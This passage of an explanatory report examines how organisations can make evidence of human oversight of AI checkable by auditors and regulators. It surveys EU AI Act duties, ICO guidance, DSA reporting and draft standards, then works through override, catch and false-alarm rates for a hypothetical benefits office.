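# Making evidence of human oversight of AI checkable by regulators and auditors

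## What oversight evidence is and what it means to check it

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system and have the power to disregard, correct or stop it. Banks, hospitals and public offices rely on it where an AI output can determine who gets a loan or a treatment, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require it for high-risk systems. An organisation under such a duty eventually has to convince outsiders that its oversight is real. The records and figures it uses to do this are its oversight evidence, and their value depends on how much of them an outsider can check.

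In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system recommends a decision on each claim and staff review the recommendation. The log entry for one claim is "approved by a human, 14:02". From this entry, an outsider can tell that someone with a staff login pressed a button, or perhaps only that the software wrote the line by default. The office also slips seeded cases into the queue. It already knows the right answers to these cases, and some of them have a wrong recommendation attached. A file lists each seeded case with its right answer, the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's decision, the date and a code in place of the reviewer's name. The outsider can use this file to count how often reviewers caught a wrong recommendation, instead of relying on the office's own total.

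In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, Phiri (2026) suggested that many organisations can show that someone overrode an AI output, while far fewer can show what that person saw and could do at the time. This is a practitioner's impression, not based on a count, but the distinction is sound and most of what follows depends on it.

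### Who produces the evidence, and who checks it

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Baum and Laux (2026) take both terms from the AI Act in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. In the example, the benefits office is the deployer and a software firm would be the provider. A reviewer examines AI outputs and may accept or override them. The supervisor is the public authority that receives or demands the evidence, not the reviewer's boss, who is called a manager. An auditor is an outside party engaged to check the evidence and report on it.

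The deployer usually keeps most of the records, and it has the most to lose from a bad result. Financial auditors face the same problem. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the United States, treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Oversight evidence tends to start out as the less reliable kind on both counts.

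Oversight takes three main forms, and each leaves different evidence. In review of each output, often called "human in the loop", no output takes effect until a reviewer has decided on it. In monitoring with power to intervene ("human on the loop"), the system acts by default while a person watches and can step in. In review afterwards, someone examines past outputs, individually or in bulk, and changes how the system works from then on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the trade-offs: case-by-case review gives the strongest control but is slow, and reviewers start rubber-stamping when volume rises; monitoring depends on people staying vigilant, and their vigilance fades; review afterwards can handle large volumes but detects harm to individuals late. Many organisations will need a combination. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026)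 argue for at least three layers, with one group correcting single outputs, another watching the system's aggregate behaviour and a third enforcing legal and contractual duties.

Someone who monitors an AI system attentively and rightly sees no reason to step in leaves the same log as someone who isn't paying attention. Planting an anomaly can reveal the difference. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, suggests in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that organisations regularly inject anomalies, where this wouldn't harm anyone or degrade the operators' work, and document how accurately and quickly operators respond.

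Case-by-case review produces many records, but they may all look alike. Baum and Laux argue that a person who must click "approve" is a working part of the decision process, and is an overseer only if they are also prepared and in a position to monitor the process and intervene in it. The benefits office staff have both roles, but a complete set of approvals documents only the clerical work of clicking "approve".

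### Three claims the evidence may support

Oversight evidence may support the claim that a person was present, that the person could intervene, or that the intervention improved outcomes. It helps to keep these claims separate, because proof of presence is easy to produce and easy to mistake for proof of the other two.

Evidence that a person was present includes login records, staff rotas and decision entries that can be traced to a real individual. An outsider can and should compare these records with each other, since an approval with no person behind it shows that no human oversight took place. But a person can be present and provide very little oversight. In Robodebt, the automated scheme Australia used to recover supposed welfare overpayments between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*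 (2025), many of them processed the notices without proper review, under targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. A log of those approvals could have been entirely accurate without showing that the review was inadequate.

A reviewer's ability to intervene depends on their whole situation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions for effective oversight: causal power (the person can change or stop the outcome), epistemic access (the person can get the information needed to judge it), self-control (the person can exercise judgment freely) and fitting intentions (the person means to do the job). Working conditions can keep people from using authority they formally have. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's public employment service sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and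 advisers had formal authority to override it. According to the EDPS, heavy workloads and a lack of clear guidance made overriding it difficult, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An auditor who read only the job descriptions would have missed these obstacles.

The direct way to check whether a person can stop an AI system's action is to test it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a monograph on running AI systems that write software, recommends following a proposed action through the live process to see whether a rejection blocks every path to execution, and running the test in a contained environment. Its author's own approval queue failed such an audit because, when components were missing, scripts bypassed the step that should have waited for a person. For systems that someone must be able to stop altogether, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper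 on AI in software security, proposes logged drills that measure how long a halt takes.

An ordinary log is a poor substitute for these trials. Janssen (2026) explains in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that whether a human was able to intervene depends on who held authority at the moment of decision and whether there was usable time to act. A bare list of actions, times and permissions contains neither, and protecting it against tampering doesn't add them. Some missing facts also can't be reconstructed later. For example, Royce Priem pointed out in reply to Phiri that whether the decision was still reversible has to be recorded at the time. Janssen's case rests on deduction so far. He has designed an experiment in which three expert panels would try to settle such questions from three kinds of record, but in July 2026 he had no results to report. He also concedes that a record with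 all the right fields can still be false.

Checking whether intervention improved outcomes means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness in these terms, as a lower likelihood and severity of harm. Reviewers who are present and able may still fail to reduce harm. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions, and found that they were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from one built to be fair. Interviews and workshops offered part of an explanation, according to the Commission's own account of the experiment, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025): professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

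The benefits office's evidence about outcomes therefore has to include the right answers, or some other benchmark, and count the correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly changed as well as the wrong ones they caught. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can introduce errors and biases of its own. Even a good score on seeded cases does not quite show that oversight helps real claimants, because catching an error helps them only if the corrected decision goes out in time.

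Good evidence that reviewers' corrections improved the final decisions also shows that reviewers could correct single cases, though perhaps not that they could halt the system. Evidence that reviewers were present and able to intervene does not show that they improved decisions. This matters for cost, because an organisation can document presence, and ability on paper, with a checklist. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) weigh such checklists against empirical tests of whether people actually detect bad outputs, which take specialist skills and may need repeating after a system update or a change of staff. One solution they consider is to add empirical tests where a checklist leaves the result unclear. That seems to rely too much on the checklist, because the Polish job centres could easily have ticked "advisers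 may override", and such a clear answer would not have prompted a test.

### Recomputation, re-performance and re-test

"Checking" a figure can mean any of three jobs, and an organisation that invites checks ought to specify which it has in mind.

Recomputation means calculating the figure again from the same data. The PCAOB calls this recalculation and defines it as "checking the mathematical accuracy of information". At the benefits office, an auditor would take the file of seeded cases, apply the stated formula and compare the result with the published catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers detect. This can reveal arithmetic errors, a denominator that differs from the one the office described, and cases in the file that were left out of the total, but it doesn't check whether the file itself is accurate.

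Re-performance means reviewing the same cases again. The PCAOB describes it as the independent execution of procedures or controls that company staff originally performed. A qualified outsider who works through the seeded cases can find errors that recomputation would miss, such as a wrong answer key or a reviewer's approval of a claim whose papers lacked the information needed to decide it. Two competent people may honestly disagree about a benefits claim, which is less common in accounting, so a mismatch needs to be explained before anyone counts it as a fault. The office also still picks the cases, and re-performance may not reveal whether it picked easy ones or warned staff that they were coming.

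A re-test is a new test on new cases, preferably ones the office did not choose. It can reveal that luck, selection or coaching contributed to the original figure. But it also measures the reviewers at a later date, when staff may have left and providers may have updated their models, so a lower catch rate does not by itself prove that the first figure was wrong.

The US National Academies make a similar distinction in *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). They use "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, which corresponds to recomputation, and "replicability" for getting consistent results across separate studies of the same question, which is close to a re-test. Re-performance comes from auditing and has no exact counterpart in that pair. In the social and behavioural sciences, most results can be reproduced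 when data and code are available, according to Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, though most papers do not share them. Results are harder to confirm with new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) re-tested 274 published claims and obtained a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 151 of them, or 55.1%. Small samples are unlikely to explain the failures, because the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The 55.1% rate should not be applied to oversight figures, but the findings suggest that recomputing a catch rate is a weaker check than re-testing it.

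### Reproducible figures that measure the wrong thing

Suppose the benefits office reports its override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. Ten auditors could recompute the rate and get the same result, and a re-test might well produce it again. But the rate counts overrides of wrong and correct recommendations together, so it can be the same for a careful team that rejects only the errors and a careless team that rejects at random, and the auditors would not know which kind of team they were looking at.

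Neither a high nor a low correction rate shows by itself that oversight is working. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and the EDPS treats a system that needs frequent human intervention as deficient and unfit for use until someone fixes it. A rate of zero is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate as not reviewing at all. Approval rates can also mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting each one. The approval rate is 100%, even though the system would have repeated a material error every time without the reviewer.

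Under the PCAOB's standard, audit evidence must be both relevant to the assertion being tested and reliable. Its reliability depends on its source and the circumstances in which the auditor obtains it. Recomputing an override rate can increase confidence in the number, but it doesn't make the rate relevant to the claim that reviewers catch errors. The standard also states that more evidence of the same type does not make up for poor quality.

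### Four properties of checkable evidence

An outsider can do little of this checking unless the organisation prepared for it during the work. Four properties of the evidence make checking possible, and each guards against a particular abuse.

- Pre-fixed measures, whose definition, period, exclusions and pass mark the organisation recorded before it knew the results, prevent it from choosing the flattering measure afterwards, a real temptation given that, as Langer and colleagues observe, hindsight can justify any approach to oversight as the best possible one.
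- Dated figures make it hard to choose the flattering period and let one good month stand in for a poor year.
- Coded reviewers, each with a stable code in place of a name, keep an organisation from hiding weak reviewers inside an average or padding the count with fictitious ones.
- A described method, in a method statement that explains how the organisation produced each figure, prevents it from publishing a number whose calculation nobody outside can repeat.

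## What the rules require organisations to record and show

The EU's AI Act is the main law that will make organisations prove human oversight. It requires far more of providers than of deployers, but most reviewers work for deployers. A benefits office could therefore meet all its duties under the Act without holding any of the figures an outsider would need to judge its reviewers.

### When the duties begin

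The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the stage that includes human oversight. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The legislators delayed the duties because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Annex III covers decisions on eligibility for public benefits, so the December 2027 date applies to the benefits office.

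Systems that were on the market or in service before the relevant date get longer to comply, and some may never have to. The Act applies to the organisations behind such a system only once its design changes significantly. This depends on when the first unit of that type and model was sold or put into service, so a bank that buys an unchanged product in 2029 can be exempt because someone else bought it in 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

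Some parts of the Act already apply. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of their staff, but since the amendment it expressly does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The supervising authorities' general powers have applied since 2 August 2026, but it's hard to see how they could use them to examine human oversight before the oversight duties begin.

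### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 is a rule about design. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able:

- to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance;
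- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system says;
- to interpret the output correctly;
- to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse an output;
- to intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

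Nearly all of these requirements concern what reviewers are able to do. The article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it doesn't set a catch rate, a false-alarm rate (the share of correct AI outputs that reviewers wrongly reject), a minimum score or any other measure of outcomes. The item on automation bias looks especially weak, because a warning on the reviewer's screen might satisfy a literal reading, and a reviewer can know about the bias and still have it.

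Article 9, on risk management, gives a better argument for measurement. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the amended text. Providers must test their systems for compliance with a group of requirements that includes Article 14, and must test "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Together, these rules imply that a provider must decide in advance how it will judge whether people can oversee the system. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, supports this reading over a looser one in which the metrics only have to suit the system's purpose and accuracy metrics are enough. It calls for an assessment of the oversight measures needed, the metrics used to measure compliance with the other requirements, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons".

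Two of the four properties, measures fixed in advance and dated figures, therefore have some basis in the Act. But the tests take place before the system goes on the market, and the provider may run them with its own staff or with volunteers. Article 9 does not require anyone to repeat them with the benefits office's reviewers under that office's workload.

### What the logs contain and who keeps them

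High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives three purposes for these logs: to identify when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to help the provider monitor the system after sale, and to help the deployer monitor it in use. For most systems, the article does not list the events to record. It does not mention the reviewer's decision, the reasons for it or the information on the reviewer's screen.

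An override is surely relevant to monitoring a system that recommends decisions, so a duty to log overrides is a natural reading, though not the only one. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper on logging, observes that current logs mostly record inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors. It argues that such logs are not enough to comply with the Act where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and the exercise of oversight. This is an argument about what the law ought to mean, and no court has endorsed it, but it shows that a provider and a supervisor could disagree in good faith about whether the benefits office's log has to contain more than "approved by a human, 14:02".

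The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The log must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

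Only this part of the Act's logging rules requires a record of who the reviewers were. The text does not specify whether "identification" means a name or whether a code is enough, and the answer also depends on data protection law. Even a complete record would not show whether the second person examined the images independently or simply agreed with the first.

Providers and deployers must both keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Providers must keep their technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. If the benefits office kept its logs for only six months, a supervisor who arrived in September to check a figure for January could find the provider's documentation but not the office's logs. An office that expects anyone to recompute its figures should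 therefore keep the underlying data for longer than six months, as far as data protection law permits. Another weakness is that the duty covers only logs under an organisation's control. Where the provider hosts the system, the office may hold no logs unless its contract gives it access.

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). An organisation can document the first three with certificates and job descriptions. Support is harder to document, and it is probably what the advisers in Poland's job centres lacked. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case.

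Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use. These must cover the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. If the instructions required deployers to test their reviewers with seeded cases every quarter, the benefits office would probably have a legal duty to do it. Providers have little commercial reason to include such a requirement, since it makes their product more expensive to use, but a public body could ask for it when buying the system.

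As a public authority, the office must also register its use of the system in an EU database. The entry includes summaries of the office's fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments, but no figures on oversight.

### What the authorities may demand

Article 21 of the AI Act requires providers to give an authority, on a reasoned request, all the information and documentation needed to demonstrate that their systems conform, along with access to the logs they control. This article applies only to providers, and deployers have a vaguer duty to cooperate with the authorities. However, Article 74 applies the EU's general law on market surveillance to every operator the Act covers, so the authorities can also use their ordinary powers of investigation on deployers.

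Article 74 also gives authorities some strong powers, mostly over how the provider built the system. Where relevant and necessary, they get full access to the provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other tests and checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. None of these powers produces evidence about reviewers. A supervisor can ask the benefits office for its file of seeded cases, but the Act does not require the office to have one.

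Article 72 also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale under a written plan. Providers could use this plan to report figures on overrides and missed errors. The earlier wording, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, required the Commission to set a template for the plan in a binding legal act by 2 February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, that includes a voluntary template. It is unknown whether the template will cover human oversight. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the articles on oversight, logging and deployers' duties.

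The July 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can order access to a system and explanations of it, require a company to retain data, question staff during an inspection and appoint independent auditors. Companies that give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request face fines. But its authority covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. If the benefits office bought such a system, the AI Office would supervise the provider and a national authority would supervise the benefits office, so each would see part of the evidence about the same reviews.

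Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation in a machine-readable format through the market surveillance authority. This is a small but practical help, because it is much easier to recompute a rate from a data file than from a scanned report. However, the right covers documentation that exists under the Act, so a test file the office created voluntarily might fall outside it.

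The Act requires little independent testing before sale. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may currently need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to certify products. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, that body must carry out adequate tests itself. For the other uses, including benefits, the provider examines its own documentation and declares that the system conforms.

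### Standards still in draft

Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into specific ones. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it can claim a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. A supervisor then has to show why the provider falls short, so the standard's details matter a great deal in practice.

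One standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, has been cited in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, records that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 then added the citation, and the standard became applicable on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions human oversight among the subjects it addresses. But the standard covers a provider's management system, so a provider can have excellent procedures for designing oversight and still sell a system that people oversee badly.

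Two other documents deal more directly with oversight evidence, and both were still drafts in late 2026. The first is prEN 18229-1, on logging. In May it went out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies and the public comment. The free preview of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) contains the scope, some definitions and a contents list, but not the requirements. The headings include storage and retention, log protection and privacy, and events that help the deployer monitor the system. The contents list has a clause called "Natural persons involved in review" in the part on remote biometric identification but no equivalent heading for other systems, which matches the limits of Article 12.

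The draft on human oversight itself is prEN 18229-3, which the German standards body DIN published on 7 August 2026 and opened for comment until 7 October. Only the contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is freely public, and DIN sells the text from €105.20. Clause 5.5.2 is titled "Testing for automation bias", which Article 14 does not explicitly require. It is unclear from the title whether the test uses real reviewers, who has to run it or what counts as a pass. The clause must be short, because the next one starts on the same page. Other headings cover reaction times, overload, periodic review of who is assigned to oversight, and separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. Clause 6 covers documentation in the instructions for use and in the technical file. Further clauses on remote biometric identification cover reviewers' independence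 and competence, and documentation.

An organisation can use these headings as a list of topics to prepare for, but it should not claim to comply with them. The logging draft carries a warning that it may change without notice and that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard.

### What UK auditors expect to see

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has published expectations that are more concrete than anything in the AI Act. They are audit guidance, and organisations may comply with the law in other ways, but the ICO warns that human review without a structured testing process may breach UK data protection rules.

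According to the ICO's *Human review*, an organisation should document how its human reviewers will test the AI system for statistical accuracy and bias. The test plan should set out the criteria, sampling method, sample size, target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerance. The organisation should keep a log of when and why reviewers override AI decisions, and report the test results to senior management. The ICO also expects reviewers to have a manageable caseload, adequate training and enough independence to influence senior decisions. An auditor can ask about these conditions where the AI Act leaves "support" undefined.

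The guidance comes close to requiring a method statement and measures fixed in advance. A pass mark consists of a target and a tolerance, and a sampling method is one of the first things an outsider would need to repeat a test. The main limitation is that the target accuracy rates apply to the AI system, not to the human reviewers who test it. An organisation could follow this part of the guidance closely and learn a lot about how often the AI is wrong without learning how often its reviewers notice its errors.

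The ICO suggests testing reviewers through mystery shopping, but only as one of its "options to consider". This means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure their input is meaningful. Seeded cases serve the same purpose, and Spanish guidance on forced errors takes up a similar idea. The ICO also expects organisations to have a process for overturning decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer". To do that, an organisation must be able to link each decision to the person who made it, so the guidance implies some form of reviewer identifier.

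### Reporting duties for online platforms

Unlike the AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, includes a duty to publish figures regularly. Platforms and other intermediary services must report on their content moderation, including how much content they removed, how accurate their automated moderation systems are and who makes up their moderation teams. The largest platforms and search engines report twice a year and other services once a year.

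The early reports were difficult to compare. Companies used different formats and interpreted the data categories differently, and the largest services reported on different periods from one another, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act* (2024). The Commission responded with uniform templates and reporting periods. Companies had to start collecting data in the new form on 1 July 2025, and the first harmonised reports were due at the beginning of 2026.

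This is probably the closest any of these regimes comes to fixing measures in advance, because the regulator sets the definitions and periods before any platform has its results. But the rules set no pass mark, and the accuracy figures describe the automated systems. Platforms must report on their human moderators as a workforce, but the reporting rules, as the Commission describes them, don't require figures on how often a moderator who reviews an automated decision catches a mistake.

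The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year under Article 37 of the DSA. Under the Digital Omnibus, the assessment of any AI in such a platform starts with the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits. The AI Office keeps its own power to investigate. However, authorities may use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees, so the AI Office cannot automatically use DSA audit findings.

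### Doubts among financial supervisors

The AI Act has partly separate rules for banks. The authority that supervises a bank's finances will normally also supervise the AI the bank uses in its financial services. The Act treats a bank as having met its duty to monitor a high-risk system if it complies with existing financial rules on internal governance, and the bank keeps the system's logs as part of the records those rules already require.

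The opinions of financial supervisors carry some weight, and some of them doubt that a human in the loop is the right control. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop. Their remarks created no new rule, and the Bank of England has no role in enforcing the EU's AI Act.

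A reviewer who approves hundreds of outputs a day can become someone to blame, while the managers who chose the system and set the workload are not held accountable. But holding managers accountable doesn't remove the need for evidence about reviewers. If a bank relies on human review to catch bad lending decisions, the executive responsible for those decisions needs to know whether the review catches them. The share of bad decisions that reviewers catch would be better evidence of this than an organisation chart. Still, the risk of misplaced blame is a good reason not to present reviewer figures as the whole case for a system's safety.

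### The four properties compared

For a deployer such as the benefits office, most of what makes oversight evidence checkable is good practice, not a legal requirement. The AI Act requires the office to keep logs, assign suitable people to oversight and cooperate with the authorities. It places no general duty on the office to set performance measures for its reviewers in advance, calculate dated figures, give reviewers stable codes or write a method statement. Providers have firmer duties, but these concern tests of the system before sale. No regime in the table requires an organisation to measure how many wrong AI outputs its reviewers catch or to use reviewer codes.

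The duties in the AI Act entries start in December 2027 at the earliest. In the ICO row, "required" means that the regulator expects it in its guidance.

| Regime | Pre-fixed measures | Dated figures | Coded reviewers | Described method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, providers | Required for tests of the system; implied for tests of oversight | Required: dated and signed test reports | Absent | Required: test procedures and metrics in the technical documentation |
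| AI Act, deployers | Absent, unless the provider's instructions ask for them | Implied for log entries; absent for figures | Absent | Absent, unless the provider's instructions ask for it |
| AI Act, extra rules for remote biometric identification | Absent | Required: start and end of each use; no figures | Implied: the log must identify the people who verify a match | Absent |
| ICO audit guidance | Required for tests of the system; absent for tests of reviewers | Implied: a log of when reviewers override | Implied: the organisation must be able to trace a rogue reviewer's decisions | Required for tests of the system |
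| DSA reporting rules | Required: common definitions and periods, but no pass mark | Required: once or twice a year | Absent | Implied: common templates and instructions |

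## Choosing measures that show whether reviewers catch errors

No rule specifies which figures the benefits office must keep on its reviewers, so it has to choose them itself. The office can estimate how many wrong recommendations got past its reviewers only if somebody knows the right answer to at least some of the cases. Figures the software already records, such as overrides, minutes per case and completed training courses, are easy to collect, but none of them shows this number.

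The office gets right answers in two ways. It plants seeded cases in the queue, and it has an independent reviewer look again at a sample of live ones. These are its invented figures for January to March 2026:

| What the office counted | Result |
|---|---|
| AI recommendations on live claims | 12,000, handled by 10 reviewers |
| Full reviews | 3,000 |
| Bulk confirmations | 9,000 |
| Overrides | 360, all in full review |
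| Seeded cases with a wrong recommendation | 200; reviewers caught 130 (65%) |
| Seeded cases with a correct recommendation | 200; reviewers wrongly rejected 20 (10%) |
| Independent re-review of live cases | 400; the AI was wrong in 32 (8%) |

In a full review, a reviewer opens the claim and decides on it individually. In bulk confirmation, a reviewer accepts a whole list of recommendations at once. All the seeded cases went into full review, and the office does not count them among the 12,000.

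### Override rate

Reviewers overrode 3% of all recommendations, or 12% of those they fully reviewed. The office should choose its denominator before it has the results. Either rate shows that reviewers have the authority to change an outcome and sometimes use it, but on its own it shows little more.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the override rate with the AI's measured error rate. At the benefits office, the AI's error rate is about 8%, so an override rate of 3% looks too low and 12% looks more than high enough. Neither comparison shows whether the 360 cases reviewers overrode were ones the AI got wrong.

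An organisation that watches only its overrides can also draw the wrong conclusion about its AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are expensive, gives a formula for this. If V outputs arrive, a share p are wrong and reviewers detect a share d of the wrong ones, the organisation sees V × p × d errors, and the other V × p × (1 − d) go out unnoticed. When reviewers become careless, d falls, so the organisation sees fewer errors and the AI appears to have improved.

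Managers can easily push the override rate up or down. If they set a quota to make the team look vigilant, reviewers will probably meet it with the easiest changes, such as rounding a payment. Managers can also discourage overrides to make the AI look reliable, as some did in Poland's job centres. Productivity targets can have the same effect without an order from anyone, because they can reward people for accepting outputs quickly, as Gaube and colleagues point out. An auditor should therefore ask about quotas and targets, and read a sample of the overrides. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* likewise recommends combining correction rates with qualitative reviews of cases.

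### Review time and training records

Review time is most useful for flagging approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the claim, such as a ten-page claim approved after four seconds. A longer review time, such as ten minutes, shows only how long the claim was open.

The office can also use review time to work out whether proper review is possible. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the condition that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each review needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If a proper review took half an hour, reviewing all 12,000 recommendations would take 6,000 hours, or 600 per reviewer, but a full-time employee works only about 500 hours in a quarter. The paper cites evidence from patent offices that when a promotion cuts the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely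 to be valid.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured what people do while they oversee an AI. They gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they failed. Part of this gap may be the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it.

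Activity logs were a worse guide than time. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but only 35 tasks included a targeted check whose results could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant misread the results. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. Ranking reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore easily put them in the wrong order. Reviewers' own confidence ratings don't help much either, since participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failed tasks.

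*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) suggests that experts could examine decision time stamps for signs of inattention. This is sensible as long as reviewers have no reason to manipulate the time stamps. Once review time becomes a target, the average can rise without anyone reading more. A reviewer can leave a claim open during a coffee break, or the software can keep the "approve" button inactive for a minute.

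Training records show that a course took place. In the programming experiment, the share of defects people fixed rose with their self-rated skill in the programming language, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A certificate in "working with AI" may therefore document the less important skill, and an office can easily raise its completion rate by letting staff retake a quiz until they pass. Exercise results would be more informative records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training with cases the trainers know to be wrong, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends periodically testing whether reviewers can find seeded faults without the AI's help.

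### Catch rate and false-alarm rate on seeded cases

Seeded cases are an established practice outside AI. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, give two examples from the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

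The benefits office's reviewers caught 130 of 200 seeded wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 65%, give or take about seven percentage points from chance alone. This average may hide large differences between reviewers, but it is much better evidence of error detection than anything in the ordinary log. A reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything, so the office also seeds correct recommendations. Reviewers wrongly rejected 20 of the 200 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%.

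*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an extreme example of why both rates are necessary. One overseer in the study had a catch rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%, so reporting only the catch rate would have made it look almost perfect. The overseers were language models, but the same arithmetic applies to people.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, combines the two rates. In its standard model, every recommendation gives the reviewer some impression of being wrong. Wrong recommendations give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from wrong and correct ones form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer rejects any recommendation whose impression exceeds a personal threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

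d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.90) is 1.28 because 90% of the curve lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre. Since −z(0.10) equals z(0.90), the office's result is:

d′ = z(0.65) + z(0.90) ≈ 0.39 + 1.28 ≈ 1.67

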